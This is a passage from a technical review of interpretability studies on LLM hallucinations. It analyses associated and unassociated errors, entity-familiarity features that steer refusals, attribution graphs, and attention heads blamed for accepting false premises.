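The divergence is 0 when the two predictions are identical and 1 when they have no token in common. Suppose only "Chicago" and "Boston" are possible. If blocking the subject lowers the probability of "Chicago" from 0.8 to 0.6, the divergence is about 0.03. If the probability falls to 0.2 instead, the divergence is about 0.28.

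The researchers call a wrong answer an associated hallucination if its divergence is above the average for correct answers, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated hallucinations, so 16% of its wrong answers were associated. The proportions for Mistral were similar.

All the prompts begin with "The", so blocking the subject leaves the first position open. This avoids the main problem with the early knockout experiments, where blocking the subject often also blocked the attention sink. The threshold is less satisfactory because it is the average for correct answers. Some correct answers necessarily fall below it, and an error that depends on the subject almost as much as a typical correct answer counts as unassociated. With a lower threshold, more errors would have counted as associated.

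### What the detectors catch and miss

The researchers then tested how well various signals separate each type of error from correct answers. For the three internal signals, they trained a classifier on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers. These are the AUROC scores for LLaMA-3-8B:

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last subject token | 0.65 | 0.91 |
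| Attention from the answer position to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state at the answer position | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |

Every signal detects unassociated errors well but associated errors poorly. The model's confidence detects associated errors no better than chance. Attention does only slightly better, because about as much information about the subject reaches the answer position as when the model answers correctly.

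The researchers present this as a challenge to the claim that strong attention to the subject signals a true answer, but both sets of results can be correct. A detector's AUROC on a mixture of errors is the average of its AUROCs on each type, weighted by how common that type is. With 16% associated and 84% unassociated errors, an attention detector that scored 0.58 on the associated errors and 0.92 on the unassociated ones would score about 0.87 overall. That is as good as most of the results of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, even though the detector does little better than guessing on associated errors.

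The proportion of associated errors is higher for well-known people. The researchers divided the subjects into three popularity groups by Wikipedia page views. In the least popular group, 5% of answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. In the most popular group, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%, so almost three in ten errors were associated. If users mostly ask about well-known people, detectors will perform worse in practice than on a test set full of obscure people. Popularity alone also scores 0.87 on unassociated errors, which suggests that the internal signals mostly reflect whether the model is familiar with the person.

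Training the model to refuse ran into the same difficulty. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B to decline 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors and to keep answering 1,000 questions it had got right. It then declined 82% of new questions of the unassociated type. It also declined 28% of questions that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly, so it didn't distinguish between these two groups. When the researchers trained it on associated errors instead, it declined only 33% of new questions of that type.

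Attention may be more useful when the answer is supposed to come from a text in the prompt. *The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) compared hallucination detectors on six open models. When the model lacked the relevant knowledge, the best detector was semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. When the answer contradicted or went beyond a text in the prompt, detectors that used attention did best. For Qwen2.5-7B and passages that contradict themselves, the best attention detector scored 0.72 and semantic entropy scored 0.47. Semantic entropy presumably did worse because the model gives much the same wrong answer each time.

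It is unclear how much of that 0.72 is due to attention. The detector combines the probability of each token with a term that depends on the average attention to the input. Since attention weights add up to 1, their average over a passage of 300 tokens can't exceed 1/300, so the term almost disappears. Hajji and colleagues also weighted the two parts to maximise AUROC on the same benchmarks they used for the comparison. The original version of the detector, which uses attention only to the previous token, scored almost as high (0.71).

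### How circular the labels are

The researchers who divided errors into associated and unassociated sorted them by blocking attention from the subject. As they acknowledge, strong attention to the subject in associated errors is therefore expected. As an independent check, they corrupted the hidden states at the subject's tokens and, separately, at the answer position. Both changes strongly affected correct answers and associated errors, but had much less effect on unassociated errors.

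The check on the subject's states is less independent than it looks, because those states can influence the answer only through attention. An answer that depends on attention to the subject will normally depend on its states too.

Measurements made without intervention provide better support. The norm of the hidden states at the subject is about the same for associated errors as for correct answers, but about 5% smaller in the middle layers for unassociated errors. At the answer position, hidden states from different questions diverge by layer 25 when the answer is correct or an associated error, with a cosine similarity of about 0.2. For unassociated errors they stay more alike, at about 0.5, probably because the wording of the question dominates. The link with popularity also doesn't follow from the labelling rule.

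A second kind of circularity affects the detection scores, because the labelling rule tends to select confident errors as associated ones. When a model spreads its probability over many names, blocking the subject often just produces another broad spread and a small divergence, whereas a confident prediction leaves more room for a large change. It is therefore unsurprising that confidence can't separate associated errors from correct answers. The low scores for hidden states are more informative, though they may partly have the same cause. A stricter test would compare associated and unassociated errors that the model makes with equal confidence.

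### Two ways to divide the same errors

Unassociated errors resemble the enrichment failures that Yu and colleagues described, and associated errors resemble the extraction failures, but the categories are not necessarily equivalent. In an enrichment failure, the model never retrieves the true object at the subject, which can look like knowing nothing about the person. Extraction failures often produce wrong answers closely tied to the subject, like "Chicago" for Obama.

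But Yu and colleagues looked for the true answer at the subject, whereas the attention test measures how much the wrong answer depends on the subject, so all four combinations of the two divisions are possible. A model could retrieve nothing about Honolulu and still answer "Chicago" because of what it has learned about Obama. This would be both an enrichment failure and an associated error. Yu and colleagues probably saw such cases, since the lower MLPs supplied misleading information about the subject in some of their enrichment failures.

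The error proportions also differ between the two studies. Extraction failures made up 78% of Llama-2's errors, while associated errors made up only 16% of LLaMA-3-8B's. Some of this gap must come from the questions. Yu and colleagues asked about things like countries and languages, where a model can easily have a plausible wrong association, while the later study asked for parents, spouses and exact dates. Associated errors also came with more certain predictions than unassociated ones, but uncertainty did not reliably separate the two faults that Yu and colleagues studied.

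The two ways of dividing errors also have different uses. If the true answer is present at the subject, a better extraction step could recover it. Whether the model's answer depends on the subject is more useful for predicting which detectors will catch the error. Neither study sorted the same errors both ways, which would be necessary to measure how far the categories overlap.

### Errors as dominant associations

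*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (Sun, Gai and colleagues, 2025) treats all these errors as contests between associations. In its main example, Olmo-7B has to complete the name of a successful singer born in New York, starting from "El". "Elvis Crespo" would be correct, but the model gives "Elton John", who was not born there. Adding that the singer never watched *The Lion King* makes "Elton John" more likely because he wrote songs for the film, even though the added detail doesn't point to him.

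They measure the association between some words $s$ in the prompt and some words $o$ in the answer as

$$\Psi(o,s) = \log\frac{P(o \mid s)}{P(o)}$$

where $P(o)$ is the probability that $o$ appears in the answer to any prompt, and $P(o \mid s)$ is the same probability for prompts that contain $s$. The words in $s$ have to appear in order but needn't be next to each other. If "Elton John" appears in 1% of all answers and in 10% of answers to prompts containing "Lion" and "King", the association is $\log 10$, or about 2.3.

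If the parts of a prompt act independently, their associations with an answer add up. The model then answers wrongly when the total for the wrong answer exceeds the total for the right one, provided the two answers are about equally common overall. In the NeurIPS version of their paper, Sun and colleagues describe the associations that lead to the wrong answer as more frequent but non-factual. The parts can't be fully independent, because every prompt that contains "Lion" and "King" also contains "Lion". Sun and colleagues offer this part of the theory as an intuition rather than a proof.

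To find the words that trigger a particular error, they create 512 variants of the prompt by replacing random tokens with similar ones, then search for the combination of original tokens that best predicts the wrong answer. They test this combination by keeping only half of the original tokens and filling in the rest in several ways, including with random tokens. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model repeated its error in 46.5% of these tests on average when they kept the tokens their method selected, compared with 19.8% when they kept the tokens with the highest attention. For Olmo-7B, the figures were 42.5% and 24.0%.

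High attention is therefore a poor guide to which words cause an error. However, the comparison gives the new method an advantage, because the method's search optimises something very close to what the test measures.

In one case, GPT-4o was asked to summarise a paper from a link and instead described a much more famous paper on the training method Adam. It gave the same false answer even when random text replaced everything in the prompt except fragments of the link.

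"Unassociated" here means not strongly associated with the subject, since the attention test covers only the subject. Such an error can still come from a strong association with other words in the prompt. For example, "The name of the mother of" may promote common names such as "Mary" no matter who the question is about. The errors that Dang and colleagues produced by training on unknown people may be similar, since they spread to questions with similar wording.

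Sun and colleagues also checked whether such associations come from the training data, which is public for Olmo. They counted how often the wrong answer appeared in documents that contained the trigger words. These counts correlated at 0.72 with how reliably the trigger reproduced the error, which corresponds to about half of the variance. The counts include any document that contains both, whatever it states about them, so an accurate article about Obama's career in Chicago would add to the association behind the false answer that he was born there.

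## How a model tells known names from unknown ones

Many of the signals that predict wrong answers seem to reflect how familiar the model is with the subject. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for this familiarity directly and found directions in the hidden state at the last subject token that separate names the model has facts about from names it doesn't. They could make a chat model refuse a question or invent an answer by adding these directions.

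### Sparse autoencoders

Single numbers in a hidden state rarely have a clear meaning, probably because a model represents far more concepts than the state has numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rewrite each hidden state $x$ as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j(x)\,u_j$$

Here $u_j$ is a fixed direction, $a_j(x)$ is its activation (zero or positive), and $b$ is a constant. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and the number of nonzero activations, so only a few entries are active for any given state. These entries are called features, and many turn out to have a recognisable meaning. Researchers label a feature afterwards, by reading the texts that activate it. They can also steer the model with it, which means adding a multiple of its direction to the hidden state:

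$$x' = x + \alpha u_j$$

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues used published SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B. They took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from the Wikidata database and asked each model for attributes such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest.

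For each feature, they computed the share of known names that activated it minus the share of unknown names that did. They then ranked features by their lowest score across the four types of name. A feature that scored 0.7 for players but 0.1 for songs would rank below one that scored 0.4 for all four types. The top-ranked features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the top known-name feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the top unknown-name feature is active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

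Such features might only detect improbable tokens in names. On ordinary web text, their activations had a correlation of at most 0.07 with token probability. This is weaker evidence against that explanation than it seems, because a feature active on about 1% of tokens can hardly correlate strongly with anything measured on all of them. A test with 283 songs released after the models' training cutoff is more persuasive. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-name feature was active for 53% of the titles and the known-name feature for 6%. In Llama, the figures were 76% and 13%.

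### Steering toward refusals and invented answers

In the main experiment, the researchers asked the chat versions of the models 100 questions about unknown names. These versions sometimes decline such questions even without intervention. The researchers added a feature's direction at the last subject token and at the tokens that close the user's message, then counted refusals by searching for stock phrases.

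The unknown-name direction made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost 100% of the time, including on a question about a well-known basketball player. Removing the direction from every matrix that writes to the hidden state made refusals much rarer. The known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly, though in one case it led the model to invent an answer about a made-up player, Wilson Brown, instead of declining to answer. The effects were weaker in the two larger models, and in Llama the known-name direction didn't reduce refusals at all.

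The SAEs were trained on the base model, yet their directions affect refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training repurposed a distinction the base model already made.

The steering was very strong, at about twice the length of the hidden state. Its effect also varies erratically with strength. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B answered Berlin when asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born. At a strength of 200, it replied that it had no access to real-time information, and at 400 that it could find nothing about him. At 500 it called him a professional soccer player, and at 700 and above the text began to break down.

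### From recognition to attention

Recognition could also affect extraction, the step in which attention moves a fact from the name to the answer position. Ferrando and colleagues found two attention heads in Gemma 2 2B, one in layer 18 and one in layer 20, that extract attributes for all four types of name. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, the head in layer 20 promotes "NBA" and "Clippers". Both heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones.

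The features could cause this difference through the keys. Leaving aside rescaling and positional effects, steering at position $c$ changes the attention score from position $r$ by

$$\Delta s_{rc} = \frac{\alpha\; q_r \cdot (W_K u_j)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $W_K$ is the matrix that turns a hidden state into a key. If the name has an attention weight of 0.5 and its score falls by 1, the weight drops to about 0.27.

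Adding any large vector can disturb attention, so the researchers compared each feature with ten random SAE features from the same layer, at the same strength. They used 100 prompts and averaged over the later heads. The table shows how many of the ten comparisons were statistically significant in the expected direction.

| Effect on attention to the name | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
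|---|---|---|---|
| Known-name feature raises it | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unknown-name feature lowers it | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

In Gemma 2 9B, the best unknown-name feature failed, although the second-best passed 9 of 10 comparisons. The counts also don't measure the size of the effect, since a small shift can be significant with 100 prompts. On the other hand, these tests used a steering strength of only 100 in the Gemma models, at most a quarter of the strength used in the refusal experiment.

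Weaker attention to the name may not cause the refusals. In Llama, the known-name feature raised attention to the name without reducing refusals. In Gemma 2 9B, the unknown-name feature increased refusals but barely affected attention compared with random features, although attention may have fallen more at the higher strength. Recognizing a name may well affect fact extraction and refusal through separate mechanisms.

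### A refusal that is on by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied the same problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. They replaced its MLP sublayers with an approximation made of 30 million features. They then drew an attribution graph for a given prompt, which shows how strongly each active feature increases or decreases later features and the output.

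When the text was not formatted as a chat, Haiku continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". The model has no information about anyone of that name, but the most likely continuation is the name of a sport. When the same question was formatted as a chat, the model output an apology and a statement that it could find no record of him.

The graph for the apology contains two competing paths. In one, features related to sports promote the name of a sport. In the other, "can't answer" features promote the apology. These receive input from features that are active in almost any chat, so the refusal seems to be on by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the refusal, and they also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.

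For Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate a group of "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group. The model then answers "Basketball". Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by changing features in the original model:

- When they activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.
- When they suppressed those features for Jordan, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".
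- When they activated the unfamiliar-name features for Jordan, the model still didn't refuse.

The third result went against their expectations. They also needed interventions much stronger than the features' normal activations, and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

The account suggests how a familiar name could lead to a made-up answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. When asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, it replied that it couldn't confidently name one. The "known answer" features were inactive for Batson, but several were weakly active for Karpathy. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model refused to answer. So recognising Karpathy's name apparently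 helped to switch off the refusal, even though the model had no correct title to give.

This is a good explanation of one error, but it rests on very few prompts. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the examples they present are their successes. Each graph also contains error nodes, which represent whatever the approximation fails to capture and have no interpretation.

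The default refusal probably comes from chat training. A forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, tested the same pair of names in the base version of Gemma 2 2B and found no default refusal. Doubling the strength of 4,697 features taken from the Jordan prompt raised the probability of "basketball" for Batkin from 3.4% to 12.5%. Those features presumably include some about basketball itself, so the increase may reflect copied facts about Jordan rather than recognition. In Haiku, by contrast, the "known answer" features produced a random sport.

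### Explaining where a head attends

The attribution graphs take attention weights as given, so they can show that information passed from "Jordan" to the answer position, but not why a head attended to "Jordan". They therefore leave out the effect that Ferrando and colleagues measured, in which recognizing a name changes attention to it.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added this missing part. A score depends on the hidden states at two positions, and an SAE can write both as sums of features. Apart from scaling, constants and errors, the score is then a sum over pairs of features:

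$$s_{rc} \approx \sum_{i,j} a_i(x_r)\,a_j(x_c)\; u_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, u_j$$

The matrix $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term in the attention score is the joint contribution of one feature at the attending position and one at the attended position. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each link in a graph.

For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the relevant heads attended to "1945" partly because of a "correct answer" feature there. Moving that feature to another option changed the model's choice. When Haiku decides whether a banana is yellow, some heads attend from the colour to "banana" if the two fit, and others if they don't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries changed the answer from yes to no. The researchers had expected the model to recall the banana's colour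 and compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence of this.

The model can check a stated fact without visibly recalling the right one first. The same heads seemed to help check whether 18 + 5 = 23, but each finding again rests on a single example. The method also explains attention scores rather than attention weights, which depend on the scores at all other positions too. Kamath and colleagues didn't apply it to a pair of names like Jordan and Batkin. Doing so would show whether "known entity" features directly raise attention to a name.

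### Do the features matter at normal strength?

Steering with a vector twice as long as the hidden state may produce refusals through a mechanism the model never uses on its own. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) tested this on the two Gemma 2 2B features, after first confirming the original findings. The known-name feature separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.87, and the unknown-name feature did so with 0.75. Strong steering with the unknown-name feature raised the share of questions about unknown names that the model left unanswered from 33% to 79%.

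They then set the unknown-name feature at the last subject token to a high but normal value, near the 95th percentile of its usual activations. The share of unanswered questions rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which is compatible with no effect. Raising the feature to the level reached under strong steering added 12 points. The earlier steering had added 46 points, but it also changed all the tokens after the name. Much of its effect therefore probably came from those later tokens rather than from the state at the name, where the extraction heads attend.

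Another test used 148 pairs of similar questions, with one question in each pair about a known name and the other about an unknown name. The model declined to answer 41 more of the unknown-name questions than of the known-name ones. Copying the unknown-name feature's value from each unknown-name question into its known-name partner reproduced 12% of this difference, or about 5 questions. Doing the same with the known-name feature reproduced 5%. With so few pairs, neither effect clearly differs from zero.

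However, the hidden state at the name does contain useful information. In a test with 500 pairs of names for the same thing, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and its abbreviation "BFP4F", the model's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when the question used the common name. Copying the whole hidden state at the last subject token from the common-name prompt into the prompt with the less common name raised accuracy by 10.6 points, but copying only the known-name feature had no effect.

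Che and Li also tested a broader direction, the average difference between the model's internal states for unknown and known names. In Llama 3.1 8B, giving known names the value that unknown names have along this direction reproduced 89% of the difference in how often the model declined questions, but the reverse swap removed only 7% of it. In Gemma, the figures were 27% and 61%. The removal may have been weak in Llama because other parts of the model carry the same information. The evidence is therefore stronger for the general idea that recognition affects refusal than for the claim that two particular features control it.

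Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, steered Google's Gemma-4-12B along a familiarity direction in a single layer. Steering one way raised refusals for well-known names from 24% to 100%, and steering the other way lowered refusals for unknown names from 73% to 0%. This replicates the steering result in a newer model, but it doesn't answer Che and Li's question about normal strengths.

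Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a feature in Gemma 2 2B that was active for 88% of invented names and no real ones. Amplifying it by up to 50 times didn't change refusals. But this feature is in layer 22, after the two extraction heads in layers 18 and 20, so it couldn't have influenced their attention. The result shows that a feature can detect unknown names without controlling refusals, but the experiment didn't test the feature that Ferrando and colleagues used.

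### Recognising a name without knowing the fact

A name can be labeled known even when the model is missing some facts about it. A player counts as known if the model gets two attributes right, even if it gets the third wrong. For popular subjects, strong associations with the name can also produce wrong answers, as with Obama and Chicago.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested recognition and knowledge on the same names in four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, and found that a model can recognise names almost perfectly while saying almost nothing accurate about the people. Simple statistics of the MLP activations, taken before the model began to answer, separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of at least 0.95 in every model. Brzezinka then asked each model five times who each of 42 famous athletes was. The smallest model got none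 of the athletes right all five times, and the larger ones got 2, 10 and 19. Under a more lenient standard, which tolerated omissions and cut-off sentences, the counts were 6, 16, 24 and 33.

These models also almost never declined to answer. Their 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes included two refusals and one hedged reply. Evidently, an internal signal that a name is unfamiliar doesn't stop a model from making up an answer unless something in the model turns that signal into a refusal.

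A more specific signal would have to concern the requested fact. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) reports directions that separate facts a model is about to recall correctly from those it will get wrong. Ferrando and colleagues looked for a similar signal just before the answer, using only questions the chat model didn't refuse. In an earlier Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, the best feature separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same feature is active in sentences about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation.

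## The attention heads blamed for false-premise answers

A model can recognise a name and have the relevant fact stored, yet still answer a question that misstates the fact as if the question were correct. In *Whispers that Shake Foundations*, Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied this error in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Meta's Llama-2. They attribute it to a small number of attention heads, which they call false premise heads. When they switched these heads off at the false object, the models corrected many more false premises. The improvement is large, but the evidence for the proposed explanation is much weaker.

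### Questions made from facts the model knows

The researchers took facts about prizes and films from Wikidata and asked each model a direct question about each one. They kept a fact only if the model's answer contained the correct object. They then replaced that object with a wrong one, for example changing the year of Einstein's Nobel from 1921 to 1920, and inserted the altered fact into four question templates.

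This left 237 of the 950 prize facts for the 7B model and 457 for the 13B model, which made 948 and 1,828 questions. It left 1,001 of the 5,509 film facts for each model, which made 4,004 questions each. Two models are unlikely to know exactly the same number of release dates, so the researchers probably stopped at about a thousand.

The paper reports that the 13B model answers 100% of the direct questions about films correctly but only 24.3% of the false-premise questions. The 100% is guaranteed because the researchers discarded every fact the model got wrong. The 24.3% does show that the model often fails to use a fact it has just produced. The 13B model also did worse than the 7B model on both sets of false-premise questions, though each model was tested on its own selection of facts.

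One correct answer is fairly weak evidence that a model knows a fact. A model that is unsure of a film's release year may guess it correctly once, and would then have little basis for correcting a question that gives the wrong year. For this reason, Lachenmaier and colleagues asked each direct question six times. They found that models accepted false premises more often when their knowledge was weaker. Some of the failures here may also come from weak knowledge.

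### Uncertainty as a warning sign

Yuan and colleagues first tested whether the models are less certain when they accept a false premise, using three measures of uncertainty on the film questions. The first is the average negative log probability of the answer's tokens, and the second averages this over several sampled answers. The third treats all correct samples as one answer and each incorrect sample as a separate answer.

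| Measure | AUROC, 7B | AUROC, 13B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Several answers | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Several answers, correct ones grouped | 0.86 | 0.91 |

The paper concludes that wrong answers come with more uncertainty, and that the third measure could detect them without an external knowledge base. But calculating that measure requires knowing which samples are correct. It therefore reflects how often the model answered the same question correctly, which helps predict whether it will do so again. The two measures that don't use the correct answer are only slightly better than chance.

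Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, found much the same with real questions. He gave five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters 1,000 questions from a Reddit forum, half of which had a false presupposition. The models' confidence in their answers separated the two halves with an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.58. The task differs slightly from that of Yuan and colleagues, who were predicting which false-premise questions a model would get wrong. Still, in both cases a fluent, confident answer is little evidence that the premise is sound.

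### Which words matter at which depth

To study the models' internals, the researchers turned each question into a cloze query by appending an unfinished sentence that the true object would complete, roughly "According to my knowledge, the object linked to Einstein by this relation is". They expect a model that accepts the false premise to fail at this task too.

They then estimated how much the prediction depends on attention to each token. For layer $\ell$, their attribution score is

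$$S_{\ell} = \left|\sum_h A_{\ell}^h \odot \frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{\ell}^h}\right|$$

Here $A_{\ell}^h$ contains the attention weights of head $h$, $L$ is the loss on the predicted token, and $\odot$ multiplies corresponding entries. If a head gives a token a weight of 0.2 and the gradient is 0.5, the product is 0.1, which is roughly how much the loss would fall if the weight dropped to zero. The researchers averaged the scores for attention from the last position to three parts of the question: the subject, the false object and everything else.

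On the prize questions, the false object had the highest scores in the shallow layers, the subject in the middle layers, and the false object again in the deep layers. The early influence of the false object was stronger when the model accepted the premise. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the false object disturbs the model's knowledge of the subject in the shallow layers. They interpret the middle layers as counteracting this by returning to the subject.

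The scores can't show this, because taking the absolute value removes the direction of the effect. The score would be the same whether attention to "1920" made "1921" less likely or helped the model detect the conflict. Attention to the subject in the middle layers was also stronger when the model accepted the premise, so if that attention reflects a check of the premise, the check is more active when it fails.

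The cloze query adds another complication because it repeats the subject after the false object. The hidden states at this second mention can draw on the whole question, including the wrong year, unlike those at a first mention that comes before the year. The model can also retrieve the correct year at the second mention, without going back to the subject's name in the question.

### Replacing one head at a time

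The next experiment, a form of activation patching, looks for the heads responsible. In a clean run, the model processes the cloze query with the false object in place, and the researchers save the output of every head. In a masked run, they replace the false object with a meaningless placeholder such as "XX" and save the outputs again. In the final run, they restore the false object, give one head its output from the masked run, and hold all other heads at their clean outputs. The head's influence is the change in the score of the true object:

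$$E_h = P'(o) - P(o)$$

A positive value means that the model favors the true object more when this head behaves as though the question contained no false object. The heads with the most influence in the 7B model, averaged over the film questions, were mainly in the first half of its 32 layers, and a few had clearly more influence than the rest.

The size of the effect is hard to judge. The paper calls $P(o)$ a logit, and its heat map goes up to 0.35. If all other logits stayed the same, an increase of 0.35 would multiply the odds of the true object by about 1.4. The paper also doesn't specify which token it scores. Llama-2 splits numbers into single digits, so 1920 and 1921 differ only in the last of four tokens. A score based on the first digit would not distinguish the true year from the false one.

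Holding the other heads fixed creates a more serious problem. If the replaced head changes the hidden state at the false object, no other head can pass that change on to the end of the cloze query. As described, the test therefore measures only what a head writes at the last position, yet the researchers later switch the head off at the false object.

The paper shows which tokens two of the influential heads, in the second and sixth layers, attend to in a film question. Both attend mostly to the current token and its neighbours. Yuan and colleagues think this causes the error, because the heads concentrate on nearby words and fail to capture the connection between the false object and the subject. But many heads in the early layers of language models attend mainly to nearby tokens, and the paper doesn't compare these two heads with less influential ones, or with the same heads when the year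 is correct.

### Switching the heads off

The researchers turned this finding into a method called FAITH. For each question in a set, it lists the heads whose influence exceeds a threshold, then selects those that appear on the most lists. When the model answers a question, FAITH sets the output of the selected heads to zero, but only at the positions of the false object. If $o_i^{\ell,h}$ is the output of head $h$ at position $i$ in layer $\ell$, and $H_{\ell}$ is the set of selected heads there, the attention sublayer adds

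$$\tilde{a}_i^{\ell} = \sum_{h \notin H_{\ell}} o_i^{\ell,h}$$

at each of these positions. Everywhere else, the heads work as usual.

In the 7B model, FAITH switches off 5 of 1,024 heads (32 in each of 32 layers). This is 0.49%, and the paper's figure of 0.56% is incorrect. In the 13B model, it switches off 15 of 1,600 heads for films and 20 for prizes.

The table shows accuracy averaged over the four templates. Among the methods compared, ITI shifts the output of certain heads in a direction associated with truthful answers, and RepE adds a vector derived from pairs of contrasting prompts. DoLa, which Yu and colleagues also tested, contrasts layers.

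| Model and questions | Unmodified | ITI | DoLa | RepE | FAITH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, prizes | 14.35% | 23.21% | 20.68% | 20.89% | 38.61% |
| 7B, films | 46.53% | 39.84% | 51.52% | 44.73% | 77.74% |
| 13B, prizes | 4.76% | 5.80% | 11.54% | 23.63% | 24.34% |
| 13B, films | 24.30% | 37.47% | 30.20% | 33.64% | 58.99% |

FAITH improves accuracy by about 20 to 35 percentage points and has the best average in every row, though its lead over RepE for the 13B model on prizes is tiny. For the 7B model on prizes, the paper reports a lead of 17.72 points over the next-best method, but that is the lead over RepE, and the lead over ITI is only 15.4 points. The paper also states that FAITH works better on the smaller model, which is true for prizes, but the larger model gained more on films.

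The averages hide large differences between templates. These are the results for films, with 1992 standing in for the false year:

| Question | 7B, before and after | 13B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Why was the film X released in 1992? | 78.92% → 94.31% | 52.05% → 82.02% |
| What was the film X released in 1992 describing about? | 41.46% → 81.02% | 42.06% → 80.52% |
| What was the 1992 film X about? | 41.66% → 65.10% | 2.30% → 49.65% |
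| Who are the main characters in the 1992 film X? | 24.08% → 70.53% | 0.80% → 23.78% |

The unmodified models do best when the question is about the release and worst when the year is an incidental detail. The 13B model can recall all of these release years, yet it gives the right one in fewer than 1 in 100 answers about the main characters. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on whether the question draws attention to the year, whatever role the heads play.

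As a control, the researchers switched off randomly selected heads, which had almost no effect. Average accuracy on films was 46.18% for the 7B model and 23.88% for the 13B model. So the choice of heads matters. But the researchers report only one set of random results per model, and they don't state how many sets of heads they drew or from which layers. Random heads from the same early layers as the blamed heads would be a better comparison. By contrast, *Overthinking the Truth* (2023), which studied heads that copy false labels from the prompt, used 100 random sets of five heads as a baseline for one of its scores.

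In the 7B model, heads selected with one template usually worked on others too. Heads selected on a single film template gave average accuracies between 64.75% and 78.32% across all four film templates, and heads selected on prize questions gave 76.63% to 77.35% on films. This is reassuring because the paper doesn't describe using separate questions to select and test heads. Two of the prize templates led to identical scores on all four film templates, probably because they yielded the same five heads.

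Transfer was much less reliable in the 13B model. Heads selected on prize questions gave averages between 38.24% and 63.01% on films, depending on the template. One of these sets reached only 2.7% and 2.1% on the last two questions in the table, about the same as no intervention. On the question about the main characters, heads selected on that same template reached 23.78%, while heads selected on the plot question reached 46.45%. Selecting heads by influence score evidently doesn't always identify the ones whose removal helps most.

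Even successful transfer covers a narrow range. The published examples from both sets change a year, so the heads might be involved in processing years rather than false premises. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested heads only one at a time, because testing combinations would take too much computation. Their list would therefore miss heads that matter only together or that can replace one another.

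### What zeroing may do to the false year

The word order of the questions tests the proposed mechanism. In the last two film templates, the year comes before the title, so the causal mask prevents the hidden states at the year from containing any information about the film, with or without FAITH. The errors therefore can't come from the heads failing to connect the year to the title at that point. Switching the heads off still raised accuracy by 23 to 47 points on these two templates, so the explanation must be different for at least these questions.

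FAITH may simply blur the false year. Llama-2 has to combine the digits 1, 9, 9 and 2 into one year, just as it has to assemble a name from its parts, and heads that attend to neighbouring tokens are good candidates for doing this. Without them, later layers would receive a less precise year from the question, which would compete less strongly with the year the model has stored for the film.

The paper's sample answers rule out the simplest version of this idea. All four of the answers it prints from models under FAITH repeat the false year while correcting it. One, for example, gives the release year of *Dazed and Confused* as 1993, not 1992. The false year must still be readable, which isn't surprising when more than 99% of the 7B model's heads still work normally at those positions. But its signal may be weaker than before, and that could be enough to change the answer.

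A simple control could help settle this. The researchers used versions of the questions with the year replaced by "XX" only to score heads. They could also have let the models answer these versions and counted how often the true year appeared. If it appeared about as often as under FAITH, hiding the year would be enough to explain the result. They could also have replaced the heads' output with an average over many other years instead of setting it to zero.

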